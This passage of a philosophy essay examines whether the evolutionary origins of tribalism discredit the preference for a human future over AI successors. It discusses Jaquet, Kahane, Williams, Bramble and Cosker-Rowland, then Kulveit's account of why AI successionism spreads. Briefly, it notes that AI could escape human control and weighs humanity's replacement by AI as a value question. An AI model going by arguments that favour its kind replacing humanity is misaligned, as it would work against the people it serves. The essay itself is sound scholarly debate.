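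The assumption may even count against tribalism. Selection favors creatures that leave more descendants than their rivals, and killing the rivals is one way to do that, as in Choi and Bowles's simulated wars. If the losers' survival was good too, a warrior who believed that outsiders' lives didn't matter was wrong, even if the belief helped his group. Someone could accept Enoch's argument and still think that tribalism is a case where selection produced mistaken values.

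### The record of tribalism

Jaquet's other argument for the epistemic premise is that tribalism has often produced false beliefs, including racist ones. This argument requires no claim about evolution, because such a record is a reason to distrust tribalism whatever its origin. He intends it partly for readers who think that evolution does track moral truth.

Some of the false beliefs are factual. When researchers sent employers equally good résumés, those with typically white names received 50% more interview invitations than those with black-sounding names. Employers who advertised equal opportunities discriminated as much as the rest. An analysis of twelve seasons of professional basketball in the United States found that black and white referees were both more likely to call fouls on players of the other race. Jaquet takes such results to show that tribalism leads people to misjudge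 applicants and fouls. Other false beliefs are moral, such as the belief that black people's lives matter less. He admits that these are harder to study, since most people don't report holding them, but he sees little sign that tribalism leads people to many true moral beliefs.

This argument supplies the kind of evidence that Vavova asks debunkers for. We already know that racist beliefs are false, so we can use them to test tribalism, as the colour cards test a patient's eyes. The test relies on a moral belief, but nearly everyone who wants humanity to survive holds that belief.

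But a process can be unreliable about one thing and reliable about another. People who confuse blue with green may have no trouble with yellow. The false beliefs Jaquet cites all concern divisions within humanity, so the critic has to show that whatever made tribalism unreliable about those divisions would also make it unreliable about humanity as a whole.

The factual mistakes probably carry over to machines. People who underrate the minds of foreigners could easily underrate those of machines, although they might also overrate a machine that talks like a friend. But the comparison between the two futures rules out these mistakes by stipulation.

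It is harder to say whether tribalism's moral mistakes carry over to the preference for humans. We can call the racist's belief a mistake because we are confident that race makes no difference to how much anyone matters. The critic and the defender disagree about whether being human makes a difference, so the critic can't assume that preferring humans is also a mistake. People have also often corrected tribalism's errors by pointing out that the outsiders were human too, which implies nothing about beings who are not human.

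A critic can answer that people have repeatedly felt sure their own moral circle was the right size, and that later generations have repeatedly disagreed. A defender can answer that earlier circles were wrong because they left out some humans, and that a circle containing all humans doesn't have this fault. The history of racism fits both interpretations. Animals would be a better test, but people also dispute whether it is wrong to rank animals below humans.

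Tribalism may also have a better record than Jaquet suggests. Soldiers often feel that they must not abandon their comrades, and members of a persecuted minority often feel that they should stand by one another. Many of us would say they are right. A critic could attribute these beliefs to gratitude, promises or a sense of justice instead, but it would be suspicious to blame tribalism for every bad group loyalty and credit it with none of the good ones.

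The record should still reduce the confidence of someone who simply finds it obvious that the human future is better. Suppose, for illustration, that she is 80% confident entirely because of this intuition, and would be at 50% without it. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the intuition is as worthless as a racist's, her confidence should fall to 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80%, or 68%. How far it should fall depends on how closely she thinks the two kinds of tribalism resemble each other, and the evidence from résumés and basketball games can't establish that resemblance.

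### What if valuing humanity isn't a belief?

Both arguments for the epistemic premise assume that there is a truth about which future is better, and that tribalism could lead us to get it wrong. In a 2011 paper, Kahane argued that evolutionary debunking presupposes moral truths that are independent of our attitudes. Pam's drugged vision is a bad guide because whether there is a kangaroo in her kitchen doesn't depend on what she thinks. But if value depends on what people care about, there is no separate fact that evolution could have led them away from. Evolution would be part of the explanation of how they came to care about anything.

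Street welcomes this result. She thinks realism must be false because it leads to the conclusion that most of our values are mistaken, which she considers far-fetched. In her view, nothing was valuable before life began, and value arose when creatures started to value things.

People can still make mistakes about value on such a view. Street gives the example of someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment than insiders. On one version of the view, he is mistaken if he would give up this judgement after testing it against all his other values and the facts. The same test applies to the preference for human survival. Someone who despises tribalism everywhere else may discover that it lies behind her preference for humans and stop endorsing that preference. Another person may learn the same history and still want humanity to go on, and he would not be making a mistake, because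 on this view the origin of the preference matters only through what each person already cares about.

A defender can also avoid theories of value by saying that the preference for human survival is an attachment rather than a belief. A man may love the town where he grew up and know that he would have loved a different town if his parents had moved. This doesn't bother him, because he never thought his town was the best in the world. Similarly, the defender could agree with the critic that he would want humanity to continue whether or not the human future was better than the alternatives.

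People can still criticise an attachment for resting on a false belief. The man might love his town because of a false story about its past, and someone might be attached to humanity because they wrongly believe that no machine could love anyone. People can also criticise an attachment for leading someone to treat others badly, as the man's would if he tried to keep foreigners out of the town. But both criticisms would apply even if the attachment had nothing to do with evolution.

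Treating the preference for human survival as an attachment weakens what its defenders can say to others. Someone who is merely attached to humanity can't tell a successionist that he is mistaken, just as a man who loves his town can't tell visitors that they are wrong not to love it. But many people who want humanity to survive think that its end would be a loss, and that anyone who was indifferent to it would be missing something. The debunking argument applies to them because they are making a claim about value. The difference may matter less for policy, since governments consider what people want and don't usually ask them to prove that they are right to want it.

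Even a realist might give attachments some role in deciding what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual* that knowing the facts about what we ought to do does not settle what to do. If that is right, someone could be shown wrong about which future is objectively better and still have to decide whether to give up on humanity.

### Williams on loyalty to humanity

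The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a loyalty of this kind in *The Human Prejudice* (Williams). He argues that the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. This is his reply to opponents who accuse people who put humans first of believing that humans matter more in the grand scheme of things. Williams says that humans are more important "to us", which he finds hardly surprising.

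A racist could apparently say the same about white people. Williams answers that few racists have ever relied on the bare reason "because he's white". When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or morals of black people. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any further claims. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we try to rescue them for that reason alone, without first pointing out that humans have language and culture.

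Williams is also unimpressed by the impartial observer that some utilitarians use as a model, a being who cares equally about all the suffering in the world. He thinks that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would want to annihilate the planet. In his view, we can stay sane only because we are unable to care equally about everything, and concern for animals is itself a human concern that we can extend from our own perspective.

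Williams also thinks that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't argue back. AI successors could, so they are more like the aliens he imagines at the end of the essay. The aliens are benevolent, fair-minded, and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that strong loyalty to a species or culture causes trouble, so they plan to rid humans of it painlessly. Some humans collaborate, and others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to people defending their culture against a more powerful one. He argues that loyalty to one's species is the same kind of ethical idea as loyalty to one's culture, and that we already use it when we give humans special consideration.

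Williams then supposes that the aliens decide things will never go well until humans are gone. Humans who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they hesitated, they could not be sure that their hesitation wasn't another selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

Williams says that the preference for humanity is group loyalty, and denies that it needs a justification from outside human life. If he is right, tracing the preference to group loyalty does not refute it.

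Singer replied that people ask which side you are on in wars and ethnic conflicts, where the question makes any doubt look like treason. He thinks we should resist the tribal instinct behind it and side with whoever is acting rightly. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams against both Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. He also objects that Williams relies on the disputable view, known as internalism, that, roughly, people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about.

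The complaint about racism seems the most serious. A racist could make no false claims about anybody's abilities and say only that white people are more important to him. He would be relying on the bare reason that Williams says racists don't use, and he would be no less objectionable. Williams can explain why most actual racists were dishonest, but he needs another way to explain what is wrong with an honest one. The lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* press him on which group loyalties are acceptable. They also point out that someone who says animals matter as much as humans is also speaking from a human point of view, and needn't pretend to speak for the universe.

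In *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism*, Jaquet (2023) suggests a way to tell good loyalties from bad ones. We have special duties to our relatives, and perhaps to our compatriots, because our relationships with them would suffer if we treated them as strangers. Belonging to the same race isn't a relationship in this sense, since white people would be no less white if they stopped favouring one another. Belonging to the same species isn't one either, because humans would be just as human if they gave animal suffering as much weight as human suffering.

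This is a good reply to Williams about animals, but it works less well against the wish for humanity to continue. Each generation inherits languages, institutions and unfinished projects and passes them on to the next, and that relationship would suffer if people stopped caring whether anyone came after them. But it needn't be limited to one species. AI successors who spoke our languages and carried on our projects could also inherit from us, so a person loyal to that inheritance would have less reason to insist on human heirs.

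Williams notices that many people distrust group loyalty in the powerful but approve of it, up to a point, in the weak. He calls the reason for this a good question but doesn't answer it. A plausible answer is that a weak group's loyalty mostly protects its own members, while a powerful group's loyalty mostly harms others. Humans are the powerful group compared with pigs and chickens. If AI systems became much more capable than people, humans would be the weak group, and their loyalty to one another would look more like that of a small nation trying to keep its language.

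Some choices between humans and AI don't involve a conflict of this sort. Williams's aliens propose to change or remove people who already exist, and who have an obvious reason to resist. The AI future a thousand years away involves no such threat. Someone could firmly side with humanity against the aliens and still be unsure whether loyalty to humanity gives her any reason to object to that future.

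## Does the argument undermine impartial values too?

The critic wants to discredit partiality towards humans but keep impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Several philosophers think no evolutionary argument can be this selective. They say such arguments overgenerate, meaning that, if sound, they would also defeat beliefs the critic wants to keep.

### Kahane's dilemma

In his 2014 reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, Kahane grants for the sake of argument that evolution explains why people are partial but not why anyone believes in universal benevolence. But he points out that universal benevolence alone gives no guidance, because it implies that everyone's good counts equally but leaves open what anyone's good consists of.

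Suppose a nurse has one dose of morphine and two patients, one in agony and the other with a mild headache. Under universal benevolence, she should not favour either patient because of who they are. To conclude that she should treat the one in agony, she must also believe that agony is bad for people and worse than a headache.

Evolution explains that belief about as well as it explains any. Street asks us to imagine a creature that relished the feeling of its bones breaking and went looking for it. Such a creature would leave few descendants. So if an off-track origin is enough to make a belief unjustified, people aren't justified in believing that suffering is bad. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore face a dilemma:

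1. If an off-track evolutionary origin defeats a belief, it defeats the belief that suffering is bad, and universal benevolence has nothing to promote.
2. If some defence can save the belief that suffering is bad, people who believe in partiality can use the same defence.
3. So evolution can't discredit partiality and leave utilitarianism intact.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer partly anticipated this problem. They replied that if every theory of well-being were open to debunking, this would show only that no theory had an advantage over the others. Kahane answers by imagining a cult whose members disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover that they all admire him because someone brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great at all, rather than resume their disagreement.

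A few ideas about the good life might survive the debunking argument, because believing them would not have helped anyone to reproduce. Kahane mentions ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths and celibate communion with God. A utilitarian could try to maximise those, but would have to stop caring about suffering. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer refuse on the grounds that suffering is obviously bad, they are relying on a strong intuition to resist an argument. Throughout his career, Singer has criticised other philosophers for doing this.

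The dilemma bears directly on the position Singer now holds. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) describes how he moved from preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy people's preferences, to hedonistic utilitarianism, which aims at pleasure and the absence of suffering. He links the change to accepting that ethics is objective. Both his hedonism and his belief in objective ethics expose him to criticism, which he leaves to younger philosophers to answer.

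### Ways out of the dilemma

A utilitarian could deny that evolution explains why people think pain is bad. Kahane calls this rather hopeless, and adds that de Lazari-Radek and Singer would find it especially hard to defend. Their explanation of partiality only works if our ancestors also had roughly the right idea of what was good for their families. A mother who was devoted to her baby but thought burns were good for it would have harmed it, and would have left few descendants. Selection must therefore have favoured partiality together with this view of well-being.

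Perhaps people can confirm by reasoning that pain is bad, and evolution just happened to push them towards the same conclusion. Kahane replies that many people would say they can also confirm by reasoning that they owe more to their own children. A debunker may answer that these people are mistaking an evolved feeling for a reasoned conclusion, but utilitarians could be making the same mistake about pain. If a debunker could show by reasoning alone that partiality is unjustified, the evolutionary argument would be unnecessary.

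A utilitarian might instead start from the conviction that pain is bad, as Enoch starts from the assumption that survival is good. Kahane leaves open whether this is legitimate, but says that if it is, other people may also start from their convictions about partiality.

This defence works better for parents than for people who prefer a human future, because a conviction has to be strong to serve as a starting point. Nearly everyone is sure that agony is bad and that parents should look after their children. Convictions about human survival seem much less firm, judging by how easily Schubert and colleagues changed people's answers. Some people are certain that a human future is better than an AI one, but they can't claim that nearly everyone shares their certainty.

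Utilitarians can also protect the belief that pain is bad by giving up realism. But this would protect partiality too, and a morality built out of human attitudes is unlikely to be impartial. Kahane thinks utilitarians must therefore choose. They can keep objective values and universal benevolence but lose their justification for believing that pain is bad, or they can keep the badness of pain and give up the other two. He expects many people to prefer the second option. Singer once told Kahane that he would be inclined to give up realism if it could not survive the debunking argument.

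A mixed view might do better. On this view, what is good *for* a person depends on that person's attitudes, but it is objectively true that everyone's good counts equally. Pain is then bad for you because you hate it, even though evolution made you hate it. Cosker-Rowland sketches a position like this, on which it is good for everyone to get what they want. A partialist can't simply borrow this defence, because partiality is a claim about how much each person's good counts, not about what that good consists of.

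On the mixed view, however, a critic of human survival may not be able to dismiss people's wish for humanity to continue as a bias. Many people have this wish, and if it is good for people to get what they want, an impartial observer may have to count it in favour of a human future, wherever it came from. Other wishes, including those of AI systems, could still outweigh it.

### What would make AI successors better?

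When the two futures contain equal welfare, a critic doesn't need a theory of well-being, because the successors have as much of whatever makes a life good as the humans do. But successionists usually claim that AI successors would be *better* than humans because they would be happier, more intelligent or capable of greater achievements. Selection could explain why people value each of these.

The debunking argument applies most easily to the value of happiness. Our ancestors enjoyed food, sex and company, and the enjoyment led them to things that helped them survive and reproduce. Selection explains why people think such feelings are worth having more directly than it explains why they want a human future, because the second explanation also requires that a feeling about small groups spread to the whole species.

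Admiring intelligence would also have been useful, whether or not intelligence is valuable in itself, because people who sought out clever allies and learned from skilled neighbours would have done better than people who didn't. This explanation is speculative, but so is the one about tribalism and humanity. Faggella's worthy successor would also surpass humans in its power to survive. Survival comes first on Street's list of values that selection explains, so anyone who distrusts evolved values should not count that power in the successor's favour.

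Evolution can also explain why people value many achievements. Impressive feats bring allies and mates, and selection would probably favour a desire to see one's successors spread as far as possible. It is harder to explain why people value knowledge that has no use. Someone who kept only values without an evolutionary explanation might therefore welcome AI systems that contemplated deep truths for millions of years without enjoying it, but few successionists would find that attractive.

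In a third possible future, ten billion AI successors live in constant agony. If an evolved origin is enough to make a value unjustified, a critic has no justified ground for saying that this future is worse than the one with happy successors. That is a good reason to reject the claim that an evolved origin is enough. But it gives no reason to think the human future is better, because if every evolved value were unjustified, the preference for humans would be too.

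### Did hatred of pain come first?

Kahane's dilemma depends on an evolutionary explanation of the belief that pain is bad. Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, argues that the usual explanation fails because it doesn't show that this belief helps anyone survive. A creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would soon die, but one that hates pain will pull its paw out of a fire without needing to believe that pain is bad. The belief could even be harmful if it made a parent so eager for relief that it neglected its young.

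A debunker can reply that we believe pain is bad because we hate it, and that we hate it because the hatred kept our ancestors away from danger. Bramble responds that animals may have hated pain before that hatred protected them. Hating pain protects animals only because injuries hurt. The earliest animals to feel pain may have hated it from the start but felt none when they were injured. Then, by chance, some were born for whom injury was painful. Since they already hated pain, they took more care and left more descendants.

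On this account, selection explains why injuries hurt but not why animals hate pain. A realist can then say that animals hated pain because it was bad, and so obviously bad that even simple creatures are aware of it. If so, this would answer Kahane's dilemma, because partiality has no similar defence. It's hard to see how loyalty to a tribe could have existed before it gave any advantage.

Bramble admits that the painfulness of injury and the hatred of pain could have evolved together. One hated feeling that warns of many dangers would be simpler to evolve than separate aversions to fire, thorns and teeth. If they did evolve together, the debunking explanation succeeds. Bramble finds this implausible because any feeling could then have served as the warning, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. We want many things not to happen, but few of them are unpleasant in the way pain is.

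This reply seems weak. A warning that has to interrupt sleeping, eating and mating would need to be far more unpleasant than an ordinary unfulfilled wish, and any feeling that unpleasant would probably seem to deserve hatred. Also, patients with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say that they feel pain but don't mind it. If what they feel really is pain, a creature can feel pain without noticing that it is bad. Bramble also concedes that something other than pain's badness might explain the original hatred of it. He has shown that the standard explanation is less certain than Kahane suggests, but his own is at least as speculative.

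### Can people feel that pain is bad?

Someone with a burnt hand may think that no theory about her ancestors could make her doubt that the pain is bad, because she can feel its badness. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* develops a similar idea about pleasure. It argues that people learn that pleasure is good by introspection, or attending to their own experience, and that this process is reliable. Many other moral beliefs may come from processes that, given their history, would be reliable only by an improbable coincidence. If this is right, an evolutionary argument could discredit partiality toward humanity without discrediting hedonism, because nobody can learn by introspection that a human future is better.

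Kahane considers this reply in a footnote. He grants that people can know by introspection that they are in pain, and what it is like, but doubts that they can also learn this way that pain is objectively bad. For a realist like Singer, the badness of pain is presumably a necessary truth, and it is unclear how anyone could learn such a truth from a sensation. Evolution could also have made people believe, whenever they feel pain, that it is bad. The belief would then seem like a direct observation even if it wasn't.

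*Against meta-ethical hedonism* raises the same difficulty for philosophers who think the value of pleasure is something beyond pleasure itself, because direct contact with the feeling would not put anyone in contact with its value. Philosophers who think the badness of pain is just part of how pain feels avoid this difficulty, but they have to explain why one person's pain gives anyone else a reason to act.

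Introspection may still give the critic a modest advantage. Someone with a burnt hand can cite the experience as evidence that pain is bad, while someone who prefers a human future has only the judgement itself. That could justify more confidence in the belief about pain. But the experience is evidence at most that her own pain is bad, not that a stranger's pain matters just as much, or that great intelligence or achievement matters at all. A successionist who relies on introspection can therefore argue only for happier successors, and needs some other support for counting their happiness equally.

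### Did the moral sense evolve too?

Jaquet answers a broader version of the objection. An opponent could apply both of his complaints about tribalism to the moral sense, the capacity that produces all our moral judgements. If people evolved a moral sense because it helped them reproduce, and moral disagreement shows that many of its judgements are false, then Jaquet's argument discredits every moral belief, including the belief that speciesism is wrong.

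Jaquet replies that there is much better evidence for evolved tribalism than for an evolved moral sense. Moral thinking may be part of a general ability to reason, which evolved because it led to truths such as 2 + 2 = 4. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Our ancestors only needed to see things on Earth, but the eyes they evolved can also see the stars. Similarly, intelligence that evolved for practical purposes may let us grasp moral truths that were of no use to our ancestors.

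Jaquet thinks moral disagreement is easy to overestimate, because people spend their time discussing the moral questions that divide them rather than the many on which they agree. He accepts that moral intuition is less reliable than observation, but says that people disagree no more in moral philosophy than in other branches of philosophy. This comparison isn't very reassuring, because philosophers disagree a lot in those branches too.

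His comparative claim is more convincing. The belief that humans matter more is a moral belief, so any general doubt about moral beliefs applies to it too, and its origin in tribalism is a further reason to doubt it. A person could therefore trust moral intuitions to some degree and still trust this one less than others.

But none of this answers Kahane. Selection could explain our belief that pain is bad even without an evolved moral sense, because animals hated pain long before anyone made moral judgements. The evidence that selection made us hate pain is at least as good as the evidence that it made us tribal. Huemer's analogy also doesn't settle which moral beliefs correspond to the stars. Some careful thinkers find it evident that everyone's good counts equally, while others find it just as evident that people owe more to their own.

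### Where could impartiality have come from?

Kahane assumed for the sake of argument that evolution can't explain universal benevolence. Andes argues that universal benevolence is open to debunking too, drawing on Haidt, who thinks that moral judgements are mostly emotional reactions for which people find reasons afterwards. Haidt traces compassion to the need to protect vulnerable children, and thinks that many other things can now trigger it. Perhaps universal benevolence is a principle people use to justify compassion that has spread far beyond children.

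Cosker-Rowland explains that Kahane and Vavova, in earlier work, suggested that people reached impartial altruism by reasoning from their concern for relatives. If that concern is off-track, so is the altruism derived from it. The philosopher Folke Tersman has suggested that impartial intuitions are a cultural legacy of Christianity.

Reciprocity and reputation might also explain impartial values. Rules like the Golden Rule help strangers cooperate, so societies that teach them may do better. Someone who settles quarrels without favouring her cousins is useful to her neighbours, who may reward her with trust and influence. She will probably be more convincing if she sincerely believes in impartiality. But these explanations work better for fairness among people who deal with one another than for a principle that covers foreigners, animals and AI systems that can't return a favour. Neighbours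 may admire a person who talks about the suffering of distant strangers, but they gain little when she sends her money abroad.

Some impartial claims could survive even if all of these explanations were true. Suppose a woman cares about her brother's pain because of kin selection, and then looks for a difference that would make a stranger's pain unimportant. She finds none and concludes that if her brother's pain gives her a reason to help, so does a stranger's. Kin selection may explain why she cares about her brother, but it doesn't discredit this conclusion. However, the conclusion doesn't establish that anyone's pain matters, or that her reasons are equally strong in both cases.

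If feelings can spread in this way, a critic of valuing human survival faces a special problem. The critic must explain the preference for a human future by saying that loyalty to a small tribe spread to eight billion people and their distant descendants. But to protect impartial benevolence, the critic must deny that concern for family and friends spread to strangers in the same way. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could avoid this problem because they were explaining partiality to oneself and one's family, which selection favours directly. The critic's two claims could both be true, but the critic needs evidence that loyalty spreads more easily than compassion.

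Andes puts more weight on a different objection: debunking arguments are irrelevant on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own view of reason. They think careful reflection can show some principles to be self-evident. If it can, the history of a principle doesn't seem to matter, and egoism is as safe from debunking as utilitarianism. If it can't, utilitarianism loses its support too.

### Can a local argument stay local?

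Cosker-Rowland defends local debunking against these critics with a hypothetical experiment. Blake watches a short video, reads some data about virtual reality therapy for anxiety, and concludes that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell her that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues, which led all of them to misread the data in just this way. They won't tell her which video she saw. Blake is no longer justified in believing that the therapy works, though she would be if the chance that she had seen the cues were only one in a thousand. Alice, who holds the same belief but read all the evidence and didn't take part in the experiment, is still justified.

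The story helps to answer two objections. Tersman thinks that local debunkers must find some moral beliefs that have no debunking explanation, or only a poor one. Regina Rini thinks that they face an infinite regress. They rely on the moral belief that some process is unreliable, so they must show that a reliable process produced it, then defend their belief that this second process is reliable, and so on. Cosker-Rowland replies to both that a debunker doesn't need to prove that the spared beliefs have good origins, as long as there is no good reason to think their origins are bad.

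By this standard, stories that trace universal benevolence to reciprocity, reputation and Christianity don't undermine it until someone has good evidence for them. But the preference for a human future isn't undermined either, since the evidence that tribalism produces it is weak. And the belief that pain is bad is still open to debunking, because there is good evidence that evolution made us hate pain.

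Cosker-Rowland tries to show that some beliefs about pain still escape debunking. De Lazari-Radek and Singer claim that evolution would not make anyone care about strangers for their own sake. Many people find it obvious that they have a reason to relieve a stranger's agony, and Cosker-Rowland thinks that at least some of them don't reach this conclusion by generalising from their own pain or their family's. If both claims are right, evolution does not explain these people's conviction. This reply has some force, because Street's account explains why a creature avoids injury to itself but not why it would care about injuries to others.

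Its weakness is the claim about strangers, which Cosker-Rowland borrows without endorsing. Selection may not be so precise. A general dislike of hurting people might have been the simplest way to stop our ancestors from hurting their relatives, and it would have covered strangers too.

Cosker-Rowland also defends local debunking for internalists, who tie people's reasons to what they already care about. Internalists support their view with fairly abstract arguments, such as those about what makes it appropriate to offer someone a reason. There is no good evidence that evolution produced the thoughts behind these arguments. Internalists can therefore debunk partial duties that would bind people regardless of what they want, without undermining their own theory. This does little to help someone who argues against valuing human survival, because internalism implies that a person who wants humanity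 to continue has a reason to help it continue.

Cosker-Rowland concludes that local debunking is possible, but only against particular kinds of reasons, such as reasons to keep promises or punish wrongdoers for its own sake. It can't show that utilitarianism as a whole is better than its rivals. In the case of AI, it might discredit the idea that we have a reason to favour humans because they are ours, without discrediting the idea that we have a reason to help anyone in agony. The second idea applies to a conscious AI as well as to a human. But neither it nor the principle that similar interests count equally settles who should exist in a thousand years.

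### Evolution or a bad record?

The overgeneration objection succeeds against a critic whose only complaint is that the preference for humans evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. The same complaint applies to the belief that suffering is bad, and neither Bramble's history of pain nor the appeal to introspection is secure enough to exempt that belief. The objection succeeds even more clearly against someone who makes this complaint and then praises AI successors for their intelligence or power to survive, because introspection doesn't support valuing those traits. The suggestion that impartiality itself evolved is a weaker objection, which shows that the critic has more to prove, but nobody has established a particular explanation of how impartiality evolved.

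Kahane thinks that anyone who uses evolutionary debunking to defend a substantive moral view will face a dilemma like the one about pain. Jaquet's argument from the record of tribalism largely avoids it, because it doesn't depend on evolution. The belief that suffering is bad has no comparable record. People have made mistakes about suffering, such as thinking that animals or babies felt little of it, but those mistakes were about who was suffering, not whether suffering was bad.

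A critic can therefore drop the claim that evolved values are unjustified and argue instead that group loyalty has often led people astray. This critic can still believe that ten billion AI systems in agony would be terrible. But the argument is then no longer evolutionary, and the doubts about comparing the preference with racism remain.

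## The origins of belief in AI succession and of AI systems' own judgements

The belief that AI successors would be welcome also has causes. If those causes are as suspect as tribalism, a critic who discredits the preference for humans by its origin must discredit successionism on the same grounds.

### Why successionism might spread

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) tries to explain why people come to hold successionism. Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, treats ideas as memes, which people copy from one another, alter and combine. Some memes spread because they are useful, and others because they include instructions to spread them. Others spread because they relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that Jaquet thinks makes meat-eaters more speciesist. Kulveit thinks successionism spreads mainly in this last way.

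Kulveit lists five sources of discomfort about AI. Many people who build it know the arguments that it could escape human control, yet they want to think of themselves as good. It is sad to imagine machines making human achievements irrelevant, and dreadful to imagine a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value. People like to be on the winning side, so they feel some pressure to embrace whatever looks inevitable. Finally, people have learned from centuries of experience that technology improves life, which is hard to reconcile with warnings about AI. He expects the discomfort to be strongest among people close to AI development.

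Successionism could relieve all of this at once. An engineer who believes that AI is humanity's rightful heir no longer has to choose between a clear conscience and the job. Kulveit thinks people assemble the view from ideas already in circulation. Some of these make humanity seem less worth keeping, such as the idea that humans are just cruel, irrational apes. Others make AI seem worthier, such as the idea that it is conscious or that it is our child. Still others make succession seem inevitable, or make it seem good for the strong to replace the weak. People try out many combinations and pass on the ones that ease the tension, so nobody has to design the view. It is more common, though, to ease the tension by deciding that the risk is low or that it is better for "the good guys" to build AI first.

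Kulveit also counts the accusation of speciesism among the ideas that bring relief. The debunking argument against valuing human survival would therefore be open to the same suspicion as the view it supports.

He says he is leaving aside whether successionism is true, so he does not present his account as a debunking argument. But it is easy to turn it into one:

1. People believe in successionism largely because it relieves their discomfort about AI. (This is the causal premise.)
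2. The relief a belief brings is a poor guide to whether it is true. (This is the epistemic premise.)
3. Therefore the belief is unjustified, at least to the extent that it depends on that relief.

This would only undercut successionism, not show that it is false. Kulveit does think it is false and dangerous, but he gives his reasons in an appendix. He argues, for example, that humans could become much wiser before deciding whether to be replaced, that replacing humanity might irreversibly destroy things we don't yet understand, and that most people want their children to inherit the future.

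The epistemic premise seems stronger here than in the argument about tribalism, because many people defend group loyalty but hardly anyone defends wishful thinking. However, the premise doesn't apply to all five sources of discomfort. Someone who welcomes AI because earlier technologies made people healthier and richer is generalising from evidence. That generalisation may well fail for a technology that could replace its makers, but a critic would have to show this by discussing AI rather than the believer's feelings.

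The causal premise has much less support. Kulveit quotes people such as Faggella, Sutton and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children". The quotations show that the ideas are circulating, but not that anyone adopted them for relief. If Kulveit is right, successionism should be more common among AI developers than among civil engineers. But people who already admire AI are also more likely to work on it, so to separate the two explanations, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they joined the industry.

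Jaquet and Cova's experiments on meat suggest a better test. Researchers could remind half of a group of AI developers that their work might be dangerous, then ask all of them about successionism. If the reminded developers favoured it more than the others did, just as meat-eaters became more speciesist when reminded of harm to animals, the causal premise would have some support. One commenter on Kulveit's essay would expect no effect. The commenter thinks most successionists assume that progress is good and never seriously consider the downsides, so they have no fear or sadness to relieve.

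### Could the same story discredit belief in AI risk?

In the discussion of Kulveit's essay, Richard Ngo objected that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Other commenters offered explanations that such an essay could use. One cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy feeling they have a secret, high-stakes insight. Another wondered whether their own high estimate of the chance of doom was comforting, since more bad news would hardly hurt and their own failures would be unlikely to decide the outcome. These explanations are about as plausible as Kulveit's, and nobody has tested them either.

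Kulveit accepted part of the objection. He said he had somewhat similar concerns about belief in doom and had made notes on it, but others had already written good posts about it. He had wanted a concrete case because abstract accounts of how ideas spread tend to confuse readers, though he agreed that he could have used several. He also said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it "almost no matter what the ideology is". If so, readers should be careful with such explanations, including his, because an explanation that weakens true and false beliefs alike is very weak evidence of whether a belief is true.

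The commenter who cited Cowen also complained that Kulveit neglected people who came to successionism by reasoning about value, consciousness and the long-term future. An argument that explains their belief almost entirely by the relief it brings could also undermine nearly all other beliefs, which is the overgeneration problem again.

Kulveit replied that he doesn't explain most beliefs this way. People stop at red lights, for instance, because the rule is useful. Successionism doesn't help anyone predict events, control their surroundings or coordinate with others, so he thinks its spread needs another explanation, and he doubts that good arguments are the reason. Ethics and the far future are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and he says almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses. He accepts that some people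 reach successionism by reasoning, but guesses that they account for little of its spread.

The point about usefulness also applies to the belief that humanity should still exist in a thousand years, which doesn't help anyone predict events or control their surroundings either. The rest of the reply depends on the arguments for successionism being bad. If they are bad, that is enough to reject the view, whatever its origin. If one of them is good, Kulveit's account doesn't undermine the belief of a person who accepts successionism because of that argument. An explanation of why a view spreads through a population may not explain why a particular person holds it. For example, a diet can be fashionable for silly reasons while a doctor recommends it after reading the trials.

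Shiller, for example, bases his argument for replacement on a judgement about climate policy, and that argument can only be assessed on its merits. A commenter on Kulveit's essay, who noted that they did not work in AI, argued that if humans will probably find some way to destroy themselves anyway, building powerful AI would at least leave something intelligent in the solar system. One can dispute the premise about self-destruction, but the commenter's conscience has no bearing on whether it is true.

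Ngo also thought it was bad practice to offer psychological explanations for opponents' views before answering their arguments. He would have preferred a neutral essay on how ideas spread, then a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an account of its appeal. Another commenter said that people have always accused their enemies of believing whatever is convenient, and that talk of memes makes the accusation sound scientific without any work that might prove it wrong.

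Motives matter when somebody offers a belief's popularity as evidence for it. If half the staff of an AI company believed in successionism, and would have found it equally comforting whether or not it was true, outsiders should give their agreement little weight. The same would be true of a group whose members gained status by predicting disaster.

### An AI as judge

Asking an AI which future would be better might seem to avoid the biases that humans on both sides may have. An AI has no children or tribe and did not evolve by natural selection, so Street's account of human values doesn't apply to it directly.

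But AI systems can acquire human biases indirectly. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text, most of which humans wrote. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models trained only to predict text, and some of those trained further, favoured the in-group and disparaged outsiders, much as humans do. If tribalism distorts what people write about their species, a model trained on that writing could learn the distortion.

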